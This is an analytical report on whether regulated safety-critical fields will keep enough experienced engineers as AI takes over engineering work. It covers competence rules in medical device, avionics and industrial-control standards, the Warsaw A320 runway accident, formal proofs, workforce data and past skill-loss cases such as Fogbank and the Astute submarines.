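Safety-critical work would be hard to staff during a long period in which AI does most of the engineering but people still have to catch its rare mistakes. A firm might then need only five experts on a product instead of 100. By the same arithmetic, one would leave every four years on average, and the firm would need one or two juniors at a time. Each recruit has a 36% chance of leaving before qualifying. A large firm can plan around averages, but in a group this small, two unlucky departures could leave nobody who knows the product's history.

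### Promotion and pay data that would tell the models apart

The models make different predictions about who gets promoted, how soon, and what seniors earn. Some entries in the table are inferences, because the models were not designed to predict all three.

| What AI does | Junior hiring | Time from hiring to promotion | Senior pay relative to junior pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes seniors more productive | Falls at once, then mostly recovers | Unchanged | Rises |
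| Makes juniors more productive | Falls at once, then mostly recovers | Unchanged | Falls |
| Speeds up learning | Falls after a wave of promotions and stays low | Shorter | Unchanged or falls |
| Slows learning | No clear prediction | Longer | Rises once seniors run short |
| Leaves too little to teach | Falls most where onboarding is expensive | Shorter | Probably falls |
| Moves juniors to weaker mentors | Steady in total, but falls at the best firms | Unchanged | Lower later for people who trained at weaker firms |

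Friebel and colleagues made a first attempt with US job advertisements from the Burning Glass Institute, comparing 2024–25 with 2021–22. They counted jobs asking for up to two years' experience as junior and those asking for six or more as senior. In finance, junior advertisements fell markedly relative to senior ones while relative pay changed little, which fits faster learning. In accounting, the mix of junior and senior advertisements changed little but senior pay rose, which fits more productive seniors. At technology companies, both the junior share and the senior pay premium fell, which fits faster learning only in the more complicated versions of the model.

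They present this as a description rather than a test. Three years is also too short to tell a temporary freeze from a permanent change, since both lower the junior share at first. Advertisements can't show how long promotion takes.

Payroll records that follow the same people over time could show whether faster learning or higher productivity caused the fall in hiring. Researchers could compare the time to first promotion for people hired in, say, 2017 and 2023. Faster learning would be the likelier cause if promotions sped up before hiring fell, and higher productivity would be likelier if hiring fell first and promotions kept their old pace.

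Shorter training could mean that juniors learn faster or that there is less left to teach them. Hiring requirements would help show which. If AI has raised the minimum a newcomer must know, employers should ask for more when they hire, as they have been doing in software job advertisements, whereas faster learning alone would give them no reason to.

Researchers could use the Swedish or Norwegian employment records to check whether juniors are moving to weaker mentors. They would rank employers by how well their former juniors were doing before 2022, then see whether graduates in occupations exposed to AI now start at lower-ranked employers.

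Job titles are a poor guide to expertise, because a firm can promote people faster just by renaming jobs. Makers of medical devices and avionics have a better guide in their signed records of who reviewed and approved each document. The time between an engineer's first day and the first safety-related test report they approved on someone else's behalf would show how long the firm took to trust their judgment.

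## What medical devices, avionics and industrial control demand of engineers

Unlike ordinary software companies, regulated firms need to keep signed approvals because an inspector can ask to see them. How long medical devices, avionics and industrial control will keep needing experts depends on whether they need them because of rules like these or because of what the experts know.

### Medical devices

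The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its quality rule for device makers on February 2, 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), the new rule incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management at device companies. The FDA will need formal rulemaking to adopt any revision of the standard, so American firms may well be working to the 2016 edition for years.

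The main requirement about people in ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, is in section 6.2. Staff whose work affects product quality must be competent "on the basis of appropriate education, training, skills and experience", as quoted in Greenlight Guru's *Understanding ISO 13485 Training and Competency Requirements*. The company decides what competence each job needs. It must also document its training and evaluate whether the training worked, according to *ISO 13485*, a guide from the New Zealand government agency Callaghan Innovation.

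The US *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) requires makers of moderate- and high-risk devices, and of low-risk devices automated with software, to follow the standard's section on design and development. A pump maker, for example, has to plan the design, review it, verify that it meets the written requirements, and validate that the pump works for the patients and nurses who will use it. If a firm fails to comply, the FDA can act against the device and any person responsible. Since February, FDA inspectors have also been able to read a firm's internal audits and management reviews, which they previously could not, so they could now see an internal auditor's note that reviewers lack time or experience.

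IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, and firms must document and test most thoroughly where one could kill or seriously injure someone. ISO 14971, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a domain expert. Its 2019 edition requires the people who carry out risk management to be competent for the task and, where appropriate, to have knowledge and experience of the particular device or similar ones.

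### Avionics

Most makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show that software complies with safety rules. The standard has five levels, based on what a software failure could do to the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, objectives that need an independent check |
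|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Under DO-178C, an objective is something the firm must demonstrate, such as that its tests cover every requirement. Where the check must be independent, it has to be done by someone other than the developer, or by a tool that does the equivalent of that person's work. The rules therefore leave more room for automation than the phrase "independent verification" suggests.

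DO-178C has no competence clause like the one for medical devices. The FAA controls who approves a design by authorizing individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to find on the agency's behalf that the design complies. Large manufacturers have units with similar powers. The FAA's criteria for appointing representatives include years of responsible engineering experience, which few of the other rules require.

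A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools. A firm that relies on a tool's output without checking it must first qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is fit for the job. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that the amount of evidence needed depends on the tool's potential impact and the level of the software it supports. A program that generates Level A code needs nearly as much evidence as the flight software itself. A tool that could at worst miss an error needs far less, unless the firm uses its results to skip other checks.

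Nobody could produce the strictest kind of evidence for a large language model, since no one wrote requirements for its billions of parameters. But the tool rules allow a firm to use an unqualified agent to write flight software if the firm verifies everything the agent produces, which takes a great deal of checking.

### Industrial control

Industrial plants rely on safety systems that, for example, shut a valve when pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for the electronics and software in such systems, IEC 61508, and a version for process plants such as refineries, IEC 61511. Regulators often treat both as good practice, though neither is a law. The standards grade safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. A level 3 function that operates only rarely must fail less than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs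 it.

Both standards have competence clauses. The 61508 Association, a group for people who work with the standards, explains them in its *Competence Guidelines* and points out that not everyone has to be an expert. Someone who installs a pressure transmitter, for example, only has to be competent to install it. According to the consultancy Primatech, IEC 61511 requires firms to consider and document people's engineering knowledge, training and experience, and their knowledge of safety engineering. *Training and competence*, from the British safety regulator HSE, links poor management of competence to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery.

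Competence requirements for staff have become stricter over time. UK guidance published by HSE in 2007 reported that a draft of IEC 61508 had turned staff competence from a recommendation into a requirement. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closes on November 13, 2026, and its listed changes include more detailed competence requirements (IEC, 2026). The list in the February 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), did not include them, so the committee seems to have decided late to say more about people. Publication is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. For process plants, IEC still sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

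Employers decide how to judge competence. Many use private certificates, which the Australian safety engineer Mirek Generowicz compared in a 2013 conference paper, *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*. One well-known certificate requires three years' experience in functional safety, and its expert level requires ten, but the standards require neither. Generowicz concludes that none of the certificates measures competence. An exam can show that someone understands the standards and can calculate how often a valve will fail, but it isn't a practical way to find out whether they can draw requirements out of the people who run a plant, write a complete safety specification, or judge how a change will affect safety.

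The skills that exams can test are mostly codified knowledge, which is where language models are strongest. A model could probably pass several of these exams and still be no help in a meeting with plant operators about which valve sticks in winter.

### What the rules leave to employers

| | Requirements on people | Main evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Competence for each job, with knowledge of the device where appropriate | Design, test and risk records that link back to requirements | Named people at the firm, subject to FDA review or inspection |
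| Avionics | Independent checks, increasing with software level | Proof that each DO-178C objective is met | The authority, or engineers it has authorized |
| Industrial control | Documented competence for each safety task | Safety specification, verification and validation records | An assessor with enough independence from the project |

None of these rules requires a firm to employ a set number of engineers, or any juniors. They don't usually require a minimum number of years of experience either, except for some authorized approvers. A pump maker with four experienced engineers and a hundred AI agents could comply if the four were competent, had time to do the work they signed for, and kept good records. The rules also allow firms to use beginners. Under IEC 61508, firms should consider how much supervision each person needs, which suits people who are still learning.

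However, a firm needs people with experience as well as knowledge, because almost every official definition of competence includes experience. A graduate who can get any fact from an AI tool in seconds still lacks it. A case where something went wrong makes it easier to judge whether requiring experience makes products safer or is just a habit of rule writers.

### The A320 that could not brake

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died. The Polish accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions under which the aircraft's braking systems would work.

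Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. They could extend only if at least one of these conditions was true:

- The shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each.
- The wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forward, could deploy only if both landing gear legs were compressed. The pilots could not override either lock. The reversers were locked for good reason, since one that opens in flight can destroy an aircraft. This happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, killing all 223 people on board.

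At Warsaw, the aircraft's right landing gear touched down 770 meters past the start of the runway, and the left was not firmly down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. Until then, the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, although the pilots thought they had landed. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the 2,800-meter runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

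Between the second touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 meters per second every second. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 1,990 meters to stop if it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, when its ground speed was 170 knots. It had 2,030 meters left at that point. The 40-meter margin is much too thin to prove that it would have stopped, but the nine-second delay plainly used up most of the room for error.

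The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew continued a fast landing in an excessive tailwind when they could have gone around. They added that the design of the braking systems limited what the crew could do. They did not discuss whether the software met its specification, but they found the aircraft serviceable, and the recorded sequence matches the logic they described. On that evidence, the systems did what their designers had specified.

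### Five tests that would all have passed

Engineers look for faults in a piece of logic by trying different combinations of conditions. The spoiler logic has four true-or-false conditions, so there are 16 combinations. For Level A software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, and five tests are enough to show this for the spoiler logic. In the table, "yes" for a leg means it bears at least 6.3 tonnes, and "yes" for a wheel means it turns faster than 72 knots.

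| Test | Left leg | Right leg | Left wheel | Right wheel | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Extend |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Stay in |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Stay in |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extend |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Stay in |
| Warsaw | No | Yes | No | No | Stay in |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left leg, so they show that it affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the right leg, tests 2 and 4 for the left wheel, and tests 4 and 5 for the right wheel. The reversers have only two conditions, so they need three tests.

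The five tests do not include the Warsaw landing, but including it would have made no difference. The requirement was for the spoilers to stay in with that combination, and they would have stayed in, so the test would have passed. All 16 combinations would have passed.

The flaw was in the requirement, and finding it takes some knowledge of how aircraft land. Only one of the two conditions had to be true, but a fast landing on a flooded runway prevents both. At high speed the wings still carry much of the weight, so the legs don't compress. With little weight on them, the tires slide over the water instead of spinning up. This is called aquaplaning, and another University of Bielefeld page describes it happening at Warsaw. Landing fast and landing on one leg first were both ordinary. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots when they expected sudden changes of wind, and pilots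 often lower one wing into a crosswind, so one leg lands first.

Airbus describes another landing, besides the one at Warsaw, in which this logic produced a surprise. The reversers unlocked once both main legs had compressed, and the pilot then applied full thrust before they had finished opening. A photograph shows the aircraft at the gate with three of the four reverser doors on one engine still open. The logic for closing the doors also depends on whether each leg is compressed.

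An AI agent could do most of the work in the table today. It could derive the five tests from the written requirement, run them on a simulator, compare the code with the requirement and fill in the traceability table. These are codified tasks with checkable answers, and they are the tasks that juniors lose in the earlier pump maker example. But asking whether "both legs compressed or both wheels turning" is a good definition of "on the ground" depends on knowing about crosswinds, tires, what pilots do when worried, and what happened to the last aircraft with a similar rule.

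Some of that knowledge is now written down too. The Warsaw accident is a standard example in courses on software safety, so a current model asked to criticize a ground-detection rule could well mention it. Flaws that have not yet caused an accident, or that are recorded only in a manufacturer's own files, would be harder for a model to catch.

### AI in safety-critical engineering so far

The trials of AI tools described earlier mostly involved ordinary software, and there is much less evidence from safety-critical work. Embedded software runs inside a physical product, and faults in it can be dangerous. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that make communications equipment, electronics, energy controls and machinery. None of the companies made medical devices or avionics.

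The companies mainly used AI where something else could check its output. Some had agents write unit tests, which check small pieces of code. One expert found that a model "becomes much better" with access to the compiler, the program that turns source code into code a machine can run, because it can then read the error messages and try again. Another described AI as an assistant whose code a developer must rewrite before using. Most participants agreed that people must review anything that affects safety or compliance, but would accept less review of documentation, tests and software that never goes into a product.

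The participants' biggest technical worry was how to certify work from models that keep changing. One participant said that a car maker can store "the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM". Some firms have started saving prompts and instruction files alongside the code.

A firm has to be able to rebuild a program from its stored code and show that it met its requirements. It doesn't have to reproduce the thoughts of the engineer who wrote a piece of braking code in 2011. Losing access to the model that wrote a program therefore seems to matter little if the code went through the same verification as an engineer's. It becomes a serious problem when a firm trusts the model's output instead of checking it, because the evidence then depends on a tool that may no longer exist.

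One company reported growing demand for domain expertise over pure programming, but said its domain experts lacked training in directing AI. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, and their firms had chosen to explore AI. The most recent models in the paper are from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the experts' views of what AI can do are probably out of date. Their descriptions of certification problems will probably stay accurate for longer, since rules change more slowly than models.

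Tan reports an experiment with a later stage of the work, analyzing the stresses in part of a wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. Tan divided the task into 17 units and decided beforehand which ones AI would do and how to check each one. An AI model wrote the program that drew the part, and the drawing passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Established engineering software calculated the stresses.

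The calculated stresses looked safe, but the evidence for them was incomplete. Stress-analysis software divides a part into small pieces, and engineers repeat the calculation with smaller pieces to see whether the answer settles. Here it had not settled enough to meet the criteria Tan had set beforehand, so the result went to an engineer for judgment instead of counting as a pass. This is a single case, run by the researcher who designed the method, and Tan does not claim that it shows safety or saves time. It illustrates a sensible division of work, in which AI does a task whose result a program can check, and a person decides what to do when the result looks good but the evidence for it is incomplete.

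### Guidance on AI from regulators and standards bodies

Regulators have focused on AI that works inside a product, such as a model that helps a pilot spot a runway. According to Tan, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that works with them as a team. A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, was still a draft when Tan wrote.

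The new edition of IEC 61508 will also clarify how the standard applies to AI, but its AI requirements cover only hazard analysis, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest. The draft software part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, sorts AI into technology classes and refers to separate ISO documents for detail. It also covers the tools that engineers use to design, translate and test software.

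When AI writes an ordinary program for a pump or a valve, the rules that matter are those for tools. For medical devices, ISO 13485 requires firms to validate software used in their quality system before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. If the vendor of an AI tool replaces the model every few months, the firm may have to repeat the validation each time. A small manufacturer could reasonably decide to treat the tool as fast but unreliable and have experts check everything it produces, which takes up their time.

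### Proof instead of expert checking

That time may stop being necessary, because AI agents can now write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line, and the same technique works on software. A proof can show that a program behaves as specified for every possible input, not just the ones tested. The spoiler logic has only 16 cases, but real flight software also involves timing, memory and continuously varying numbers, so no firm could test every combination.

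In avionics, a supplement to DO-178C called DO-333 already allows firms to replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of software. Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests for some of the A380's software. The main obstacle to using proofs in other fields has been cost, because writing them took scarce specialists a long time.

Agents could remove most of that cost without anyone having to trust them. Tan stresses that checking is separate from generating, since a deterministic checker can decide whether a property holds however the work was produced. The model can be unpredictable, and its vendor can retire it the following year, because the firm needs to qualify only the checker, a much smaller program that stays the same.

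Proofs could save a lot of expert time. The pump maker in the earlier example needed 100 hours of it a day to review 200 test procedures. If proofs covered the same behavior, the experts might only have to review the 20 properties that the agents had proved. At two hours each, that would take 40 hours, the work of five people instead of more than twelve. The saving would be smaller in practice, because proofs can't replace tests on real hardware, such as checking that the alarm is loud enough to hear in a busy ward.

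A proof is still only as good as the statement it proves. Tan calls the match between a formal statement and the original requirement its fidelity, and cites the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who argued that a specification satisfies a requirement only in combination with knowledge of the world. The Warsaw logic can be written as three statements:

- Requirement: the spoilers can extend when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.
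- Assumption: the aircraft is on the runway when, and only when, both legs bear 6.3 tonnes or both wheels turn faster than 72 knots.
- Specification: the computer lets the spoilers extend when, and only when, both legs bear 6.3 tonnes or both wheels turn faster than 72 knots.

The requirement follows from the other two, and a proof checker would accept the argument, but the assumption was false for nine seconds at Warsaw.

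Supporters of formal methods can reasonably reply that someone has to state the assumption to write the proof, and a pilot who can't read code could then quickly object to it. Without the proof, the assumption might go unnoticed in a design that only programmers read. Formal methods would then reduce the need for experts by showing a few of them exactly where to look. Tools such as NASA's FRET, which translates structured English requirements into formal logic, can help with stating assumptions.

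The Warsaw accident also complicates the case for the value of experience. Airbus's designers and the authorities that certified the A320 were highly experienced, yet they missed the flaw in the requirement. An AI agent could now simulate 100,000 landings with different speeds, winds, bank angles and depths of water, then list every one in which the spoilers were late. This would probably have found the problem if the simulator included aquaplaning and the effect of lift on the landing gear. Someone would have had to know to include those effects, though a good general model of landings might already have them.

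Human review also has known weaknesses. Tan cites research in which both beginners and experts relied too much on automation, and training alone did not prevent it. In another study Tan cites, people given an AI system's explanations accepted more of its recommendations, including wrong ones. An expert who reviews 16 AI-drafted procedures in a day may catch fewer errors than a reader would assume from the signatures. Using a second AI model as the reviewer only partly solves this. Tan also cites research on more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies, so a second model may well miss the first one's errors.

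Proof and simulation will probably take over much of the work of checking code against requirements, and firms will need fewer people for it. The argument is much weaker for checking the requirements themselves. Agents may become good at that too, but a proof can't show that they have, because it can't test whether the requirements fit the real world. For now, regulated firms probably need fewer expert hours per product, with a larger share of those hours spent on assumptions.

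### What would settle whether rules or knowledge create the need

Researchers could use manufacturers' files to test directly how well engineers and AI agents find flawed requirements. The FDA requires device makers to keep records of complaints about possible device failures and of their investigations. Some of these investigations end with a change to a requirement. Researchers could collect the requirements as they stood before each complaint and ask three groups to look for flaws: agents alone, new engineers with agents, and experienced engineers who had never worked on that product, also with agents. Confidential records are better for this than famous accidents, which are in the models' training data. The researchers would count the real flaws each group found and the harmless requirements it flagged by mistake.

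If agents alone did as well as experienced engineers, experts would be needed mostly because the rules require them, and regulators could relax those rules. If the experienced engineers found many flaws that the others missed, the rules would be serving a real purpose.

A good result for the agents would be convincing only if it came from many cases. Under a standard statistical rule that Tan gives, a system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate no higher than about 3/*n*. An agent that missed none of 300 flaws could still miss 1% of flaws, and lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 flaws. Few firms have nearly that many, so they would have to pool their records, and the result would hold only for the version of the agent they tested.

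Researchers could also look at whether firms use experts when no rule requires it. DO-178C sets no objectives for Level E software, and the FDA exempts most low-risk devices from design controls. If firms still assign experienced engineers to review these products, they presumably think the engineers' knowledge is worth the money. The comparison is imperfect because failures of these products also do less harm. A rule change would allow a better comparison, for example if regulators began to accept AI-written proofs in place of a review that people now do. If some firms then kept paying for experts while their competitors stopped, that would be stronger evidence that the rule was not the only reason to employ them.

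## Where the next experts in regulated fields will come from

Most people who will be experts on a pump or a flight computer in 2036 have already started work or will within a few years. So far there is little sign that the fall in junior hiring is keeping them out. Westby and colleagues found no shift away from juniors in mechanical engineering, and the number of young people in office and engineering jobs at goods-producing firms was still growing in 2024. But both findings are indirect and predate the agents that can complete long assignments unaided.

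### What the workforce figures show

There are no official statistics on junior vacancies in medical devices, avionics or industrial control, or on how long engineers in those fields take to qualify. Some functional safety certificates require three or ten years of experience, but these are thresholds set by the certifiers, not measurements of how long qualifying takes.

Official figures on age are better. The table uses US averages for 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* and *Employed persons by detailed industry and age*. The last three rows cover everyone in the industry, including factory and sales staff.

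| Group | Workers | Median age | Under 35 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 161 million | 42.2 | 34% | 23% |
| Software developers | 2.1 million | 38.8 | 42% | 13% |
| Mechanical engineers | 389,000 | 40.4 | 39% | 21% |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 266,000 | 42.9 | 32% | 23% |
| Aerospace engineers | 182,000 | 41.5 | 38% | 23% |
| Aircraft and parts makers | 938,000 | 43.3 | 34% | 25% |
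| Medical equipment makers | 685,000 | 44.2 | 26% | 24% |
| Makers of control, measuring and electromedical instruments | 162,000 | 44.3 | 27% | 28% |

Aerospace engineers are about as old as other American workers, with 1.7 people under 35 for each one aged 55 or over. Medical equipment and instrument makers have noticeably fewer young staff, but the figures don't show whether that is true of their engineers.

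The survey behind the table is too small to provide much detail. The table has no row for control engineers and no median age for the country's 25,000 biomedical engineers. The estimate of 14,000 aerospace engineers aged 20 to 24 probably rests on a handful of interviews a month, so even a sharp fall in junior hiring could take years to distinguish from sampling noise.

Industry bodies describe a more urgent situation. Fortune's *America's defense industry is going gray* (2013) reported a survey in which 9.6% of aerospace and defense staff could already retire, a share forecast to reach 18.5% by 2017. A later survey by the consultancy PwC, reported in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *High turnover rate keeps growing for A&D workforce*, found that 25% of staff were at or past retirement age. PwC observed that many people who could retire had stayed on. Forecasts of who can retire are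 therefore a poor guide to when experts will leave, but a firm that relies on people working past retirement age could lose several of them in one year.

Turnover may be the bigger problem. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Accelerating Progress* (2025) puts attrition at nearly 15% in 2024. If seniors and juniors at the pump maker both left at that rate, it would need 88 juniors to maintain 100 seniors, instead of 28. Few engineering departments have that many juniors per senior, so firms with high turnover must hire heavily from each other and from other industries to get experienced people. PwC and AIA's *On the Horizon* (2024) attributes "unsustainable tenure distributions" to weak workforce planning. The association has reasons to stress shortages, and its attrition figure covers all staff, including those who stay in the industry by moving to a competitor.

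Official projections are less alarming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US aerospace engineers to grow 6% from 2024 to 2034, with about 4,500 openings a year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Canadian Occupational Projection System* forecasts that supply and demand for aerospace engineers will be broadly in line until 2033. But the Canadian projection counts graduates, immigrants and people changing occupation as supply, so balanced numbers don't guarantee that any of them know flight controls.

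### How harm could arrive even if these employers keep hiring

Regulated firms recruit some of their senior engineers from ordinary software companies, which paid to train them. Suppose the pump maker hires two of the five seniors it replaces each year from these companies. It needs only about 17 juniors of its own to supply the other three. If the hiring freeze at ordinary software companies halves that outside supply, the pump maker needs 22 juniors. Juniors take several years to qualify, so it needs the extra ones that long before the outside supply shrinks. Software companies could start running short of people with about five years' experience around 2028, so the pump maker should be hiring the extra juniors now.

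Fewer students are also choosing computing, after a decade of rapid growth. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), undergraduate computing enrollment at four-year US institutions fell 8.1% in fall 2025, to about 606,000, and graduate computing enrollment fell 14%, although total enrollment grew. The decline continued in spring 2026, when its *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* recorded falls of 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year ones.

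A Clearinghouse researcher quoted by Michigan Public (2026) attributes the shift away from computing partly to AI and partly to a drop in international students. The drop at graduate level, mostly in master's programs, followed federal limits on student visas and cuts to research funding. International students can rarely take US defense jobs that require a security clearance, so the drop will probably affect makers of medical devices and industrial controls more than makers of military avionics.

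The fall in computing enrollment is less threatening to regulated fields than it looks. Employers in these fields hire few people relative to the number of computing students, and they also recruit from mechanical, electrical, aerospace and biomedical engineering, which these figures don't include. The fall will matter if it spreads to those subjects, or if software companies resume hiring around 2030 and compete for smaller graduating classes.

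The third danger is inside the regulated firms. Yu and Moon call it "absorption" when seniors use an AI tool to do work they used to hand to juniors. At a device firm, that work would be writing test procedures and documentation and tracing failures. The firm may hire as many graduates as ever while they learn less. Yu and Moon suggest that this loss does not correct itself, because seniors and juniors each see only part of it. Absorption is the most serious of the three dangers because better recruitment doesn't prevent it, and some makers of embedded software already have agents write unit tests.

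### A good time to recruit

However, the fall in hiring elsewhere may be helping regulated employers. A device maker that used to lose its best applicants to internet companies can now hire them. The Aerospace Industries Association reports that the US aerospace and defense workforce grew by 4.8% from 2022 to 2023, while software firms were cutting back. No one has counted how many of the new workers were graduates who would otherwise have joined a software firm.

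This advantage may last only a few years. Students who started a four-year degree in fall 2024, before enrollment declined, will graduate in 2028, and later classes will be smaller. Graduates who wanted to write consumer software may also leave regulated firms when ordinary software firms start hiring again, perhaps just as they become useful. A regulated firm that hires more juniors now still has a good chance of keeping enough of them, particularly if what they learn is specific to its products.

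### Fogbank

The supply of experts did fail in two weapons programs. One involved Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the government later closed and dismantled the production facility. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

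The NNSA had foreseen the difficulty and planned to build a new facility early enough for two years of practice, experiment in an existing small pilot plant, and develop a substitute material. But the facility opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programs. It also set the substitute aside, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

In March 2007, the agency discovered problems with its final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the problems cost $69 million. About a third went to fixing production, a third to reviving the substitute, and a third to keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

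The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory of what caused the bad batches. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The new process produced a purer material than the old one, but the warhead needed an impurity whose importance nobody had recognized. Better records of the official procedure might not have helped, since the people writing them would have had no reason to mention the impurity.

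In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it had never forgotten the recipe and that retirements had only complicated the job of building a new plant. The Center also denies that the delays prove an erosion of expertise. GAO puts most of the blame on management, noting that the new facility's one-year delay almost exactly matches the program's. These explanations are compatible. The agency had to relearn the process because it had closed the plant and lost the people, and poor management used up the time set aside for relearning.

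The Fogbank case is only loosely similar to the present, because Fogbank production stopped altogether, whereas a pump maker that hires no juniors keeps making pumps with its experienced staff. A firm would be closer to the Fogbank case if it let AI agents run a process for ten years, lost the people who understood it, and then had to change the product. The NNSA took about eight years to get from the decision to restart production to a working process.

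### The Astute submarines

Britain's Astute submarine program is a closer match, because the skills that had faded were in engineering design. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, reviewed the program for the UK Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). Almost 20 years had passed since British engineers designed the previous class of nuclear submarine, and in that time employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000 and many suppliers had left the business. The yard kept some people working on surface ships, but designing a fairly simple ship is very different from designing a nuclear submarine. Engineers from ordinary software firms might likewise need years to become useful on flight controls.

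When the ministry signed the contract in 1997, it and the contractor assumed that three-dimensional design software would save a lot of labor. But the software needed extensive adaptation, few British designers had experience with it, and it raised costs instead. By August 2002, the work was more than three years behind schedule and hundreds of millions of pounds over budget.

Britain recovered by borrowing experts from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. From 2003, about 100 of its designers and managers helped set up the software, produce drawings and plan construction, and one of them eventually ran the project at Barrow. The Royal Navy commissioned the first boat in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract. Official estimates from 2009 put the program £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price and the first boat 57 months behind schedule. Costs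 kept rising, and the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011) recorded an increase of £1 billion over three years.

No one can say how much of this came from lost skills, because a lot else went wrong. The ministry had handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and had cut its own team at the yard from 50 people to four. The contract paid the yard by the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so workers installed some before the drawings were ready and later had to rip it out. RAND faults the ministry for failing to allow for the cost of rebuilding, but doesn't conclude that a country should never let such a gap open.

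The closest parallel with the present is the hope that new software would make up for scarce designers, but using the software well turned out to take experience. AI agents are far more capable than 1990s design tools and already speed up coding, so the comparison applies mainly to judgments the agents can't yet make. Also, Barrow lost its people because orders dried up, while regulated firms today still have plenty of work.

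Britain could get help from Electric Boat because the American firm had kept designing submarines. The present could be worse in that respect, because if most employers stop training engineers at the same time, there may be no firm to borrow experts from.

### Paying for continuity, residencies and levies

Britain has since paid to avoid another gap in submarine production. After a 2010 defense review postponed the next submarine program, the ministry slowed work on the Astute boats so that production would not stop again. According to DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy faces shortage of attack submarines*, the National Audit Office calculated that the delays would add £200 million to the cost and leave the navy short of submarines. That is about a seventh of the earlier overrun, but nobody knows what a second gap would have cost. Governments can do this only where they are the main customer, as in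 submarines and military avionics.

New American doctors typically spend at least three years in a supervised hospital residency, and the public insurer Medicare pays hospitals part of the cost. A similar grant for engineers would have to make up for the value juniors' work has lost because of AI. At the pump maker, AI increased the yearly loss on each junior from $10,000 to $70,000, so a grant of $60,000 a year would bring the loss back to $10,000. Supporting 1,000 juniors for three years would cost $180 million.

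Residencies work in medicine partly because doctors can't get a license without supervised training, so neither they nor the hospitals can skip it. Most engineers in regulated fields don't need a license, and a firm could take a training grant and give the junior little to do. Public funding can also limit how many people get trained. In 1997, Congress capped the number of residency places Medicare supports, and it has added few since.

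A levy would instead charge every employer and refund those that train, which addresses the poaching problem directly, but it would have to be large. With 100 seniors on $180,000 and 28 juniors on $100,000, the pump maker's engineering payroll is $20.8 million. Replacing the lost $60,000 per junior would cost $1.7 million a year, or about 8% of that payroll. The UK's apprenticeship levy, in force since 2017, takes 0.5% of large employers' whole payroll. Apprenticeship starts in England fell after it began, and employers spent much of the money on people who already worked for them.

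Most of the Swiss firms' training cuts reflected forecasts that they would need fewer specialists, so a general training subsidy would mostly pay for skills that firms expect to need less. Grants limited to safety-critical work would waste less money, because a shortage of specialists there would do more damage if the forecasts were wrong.

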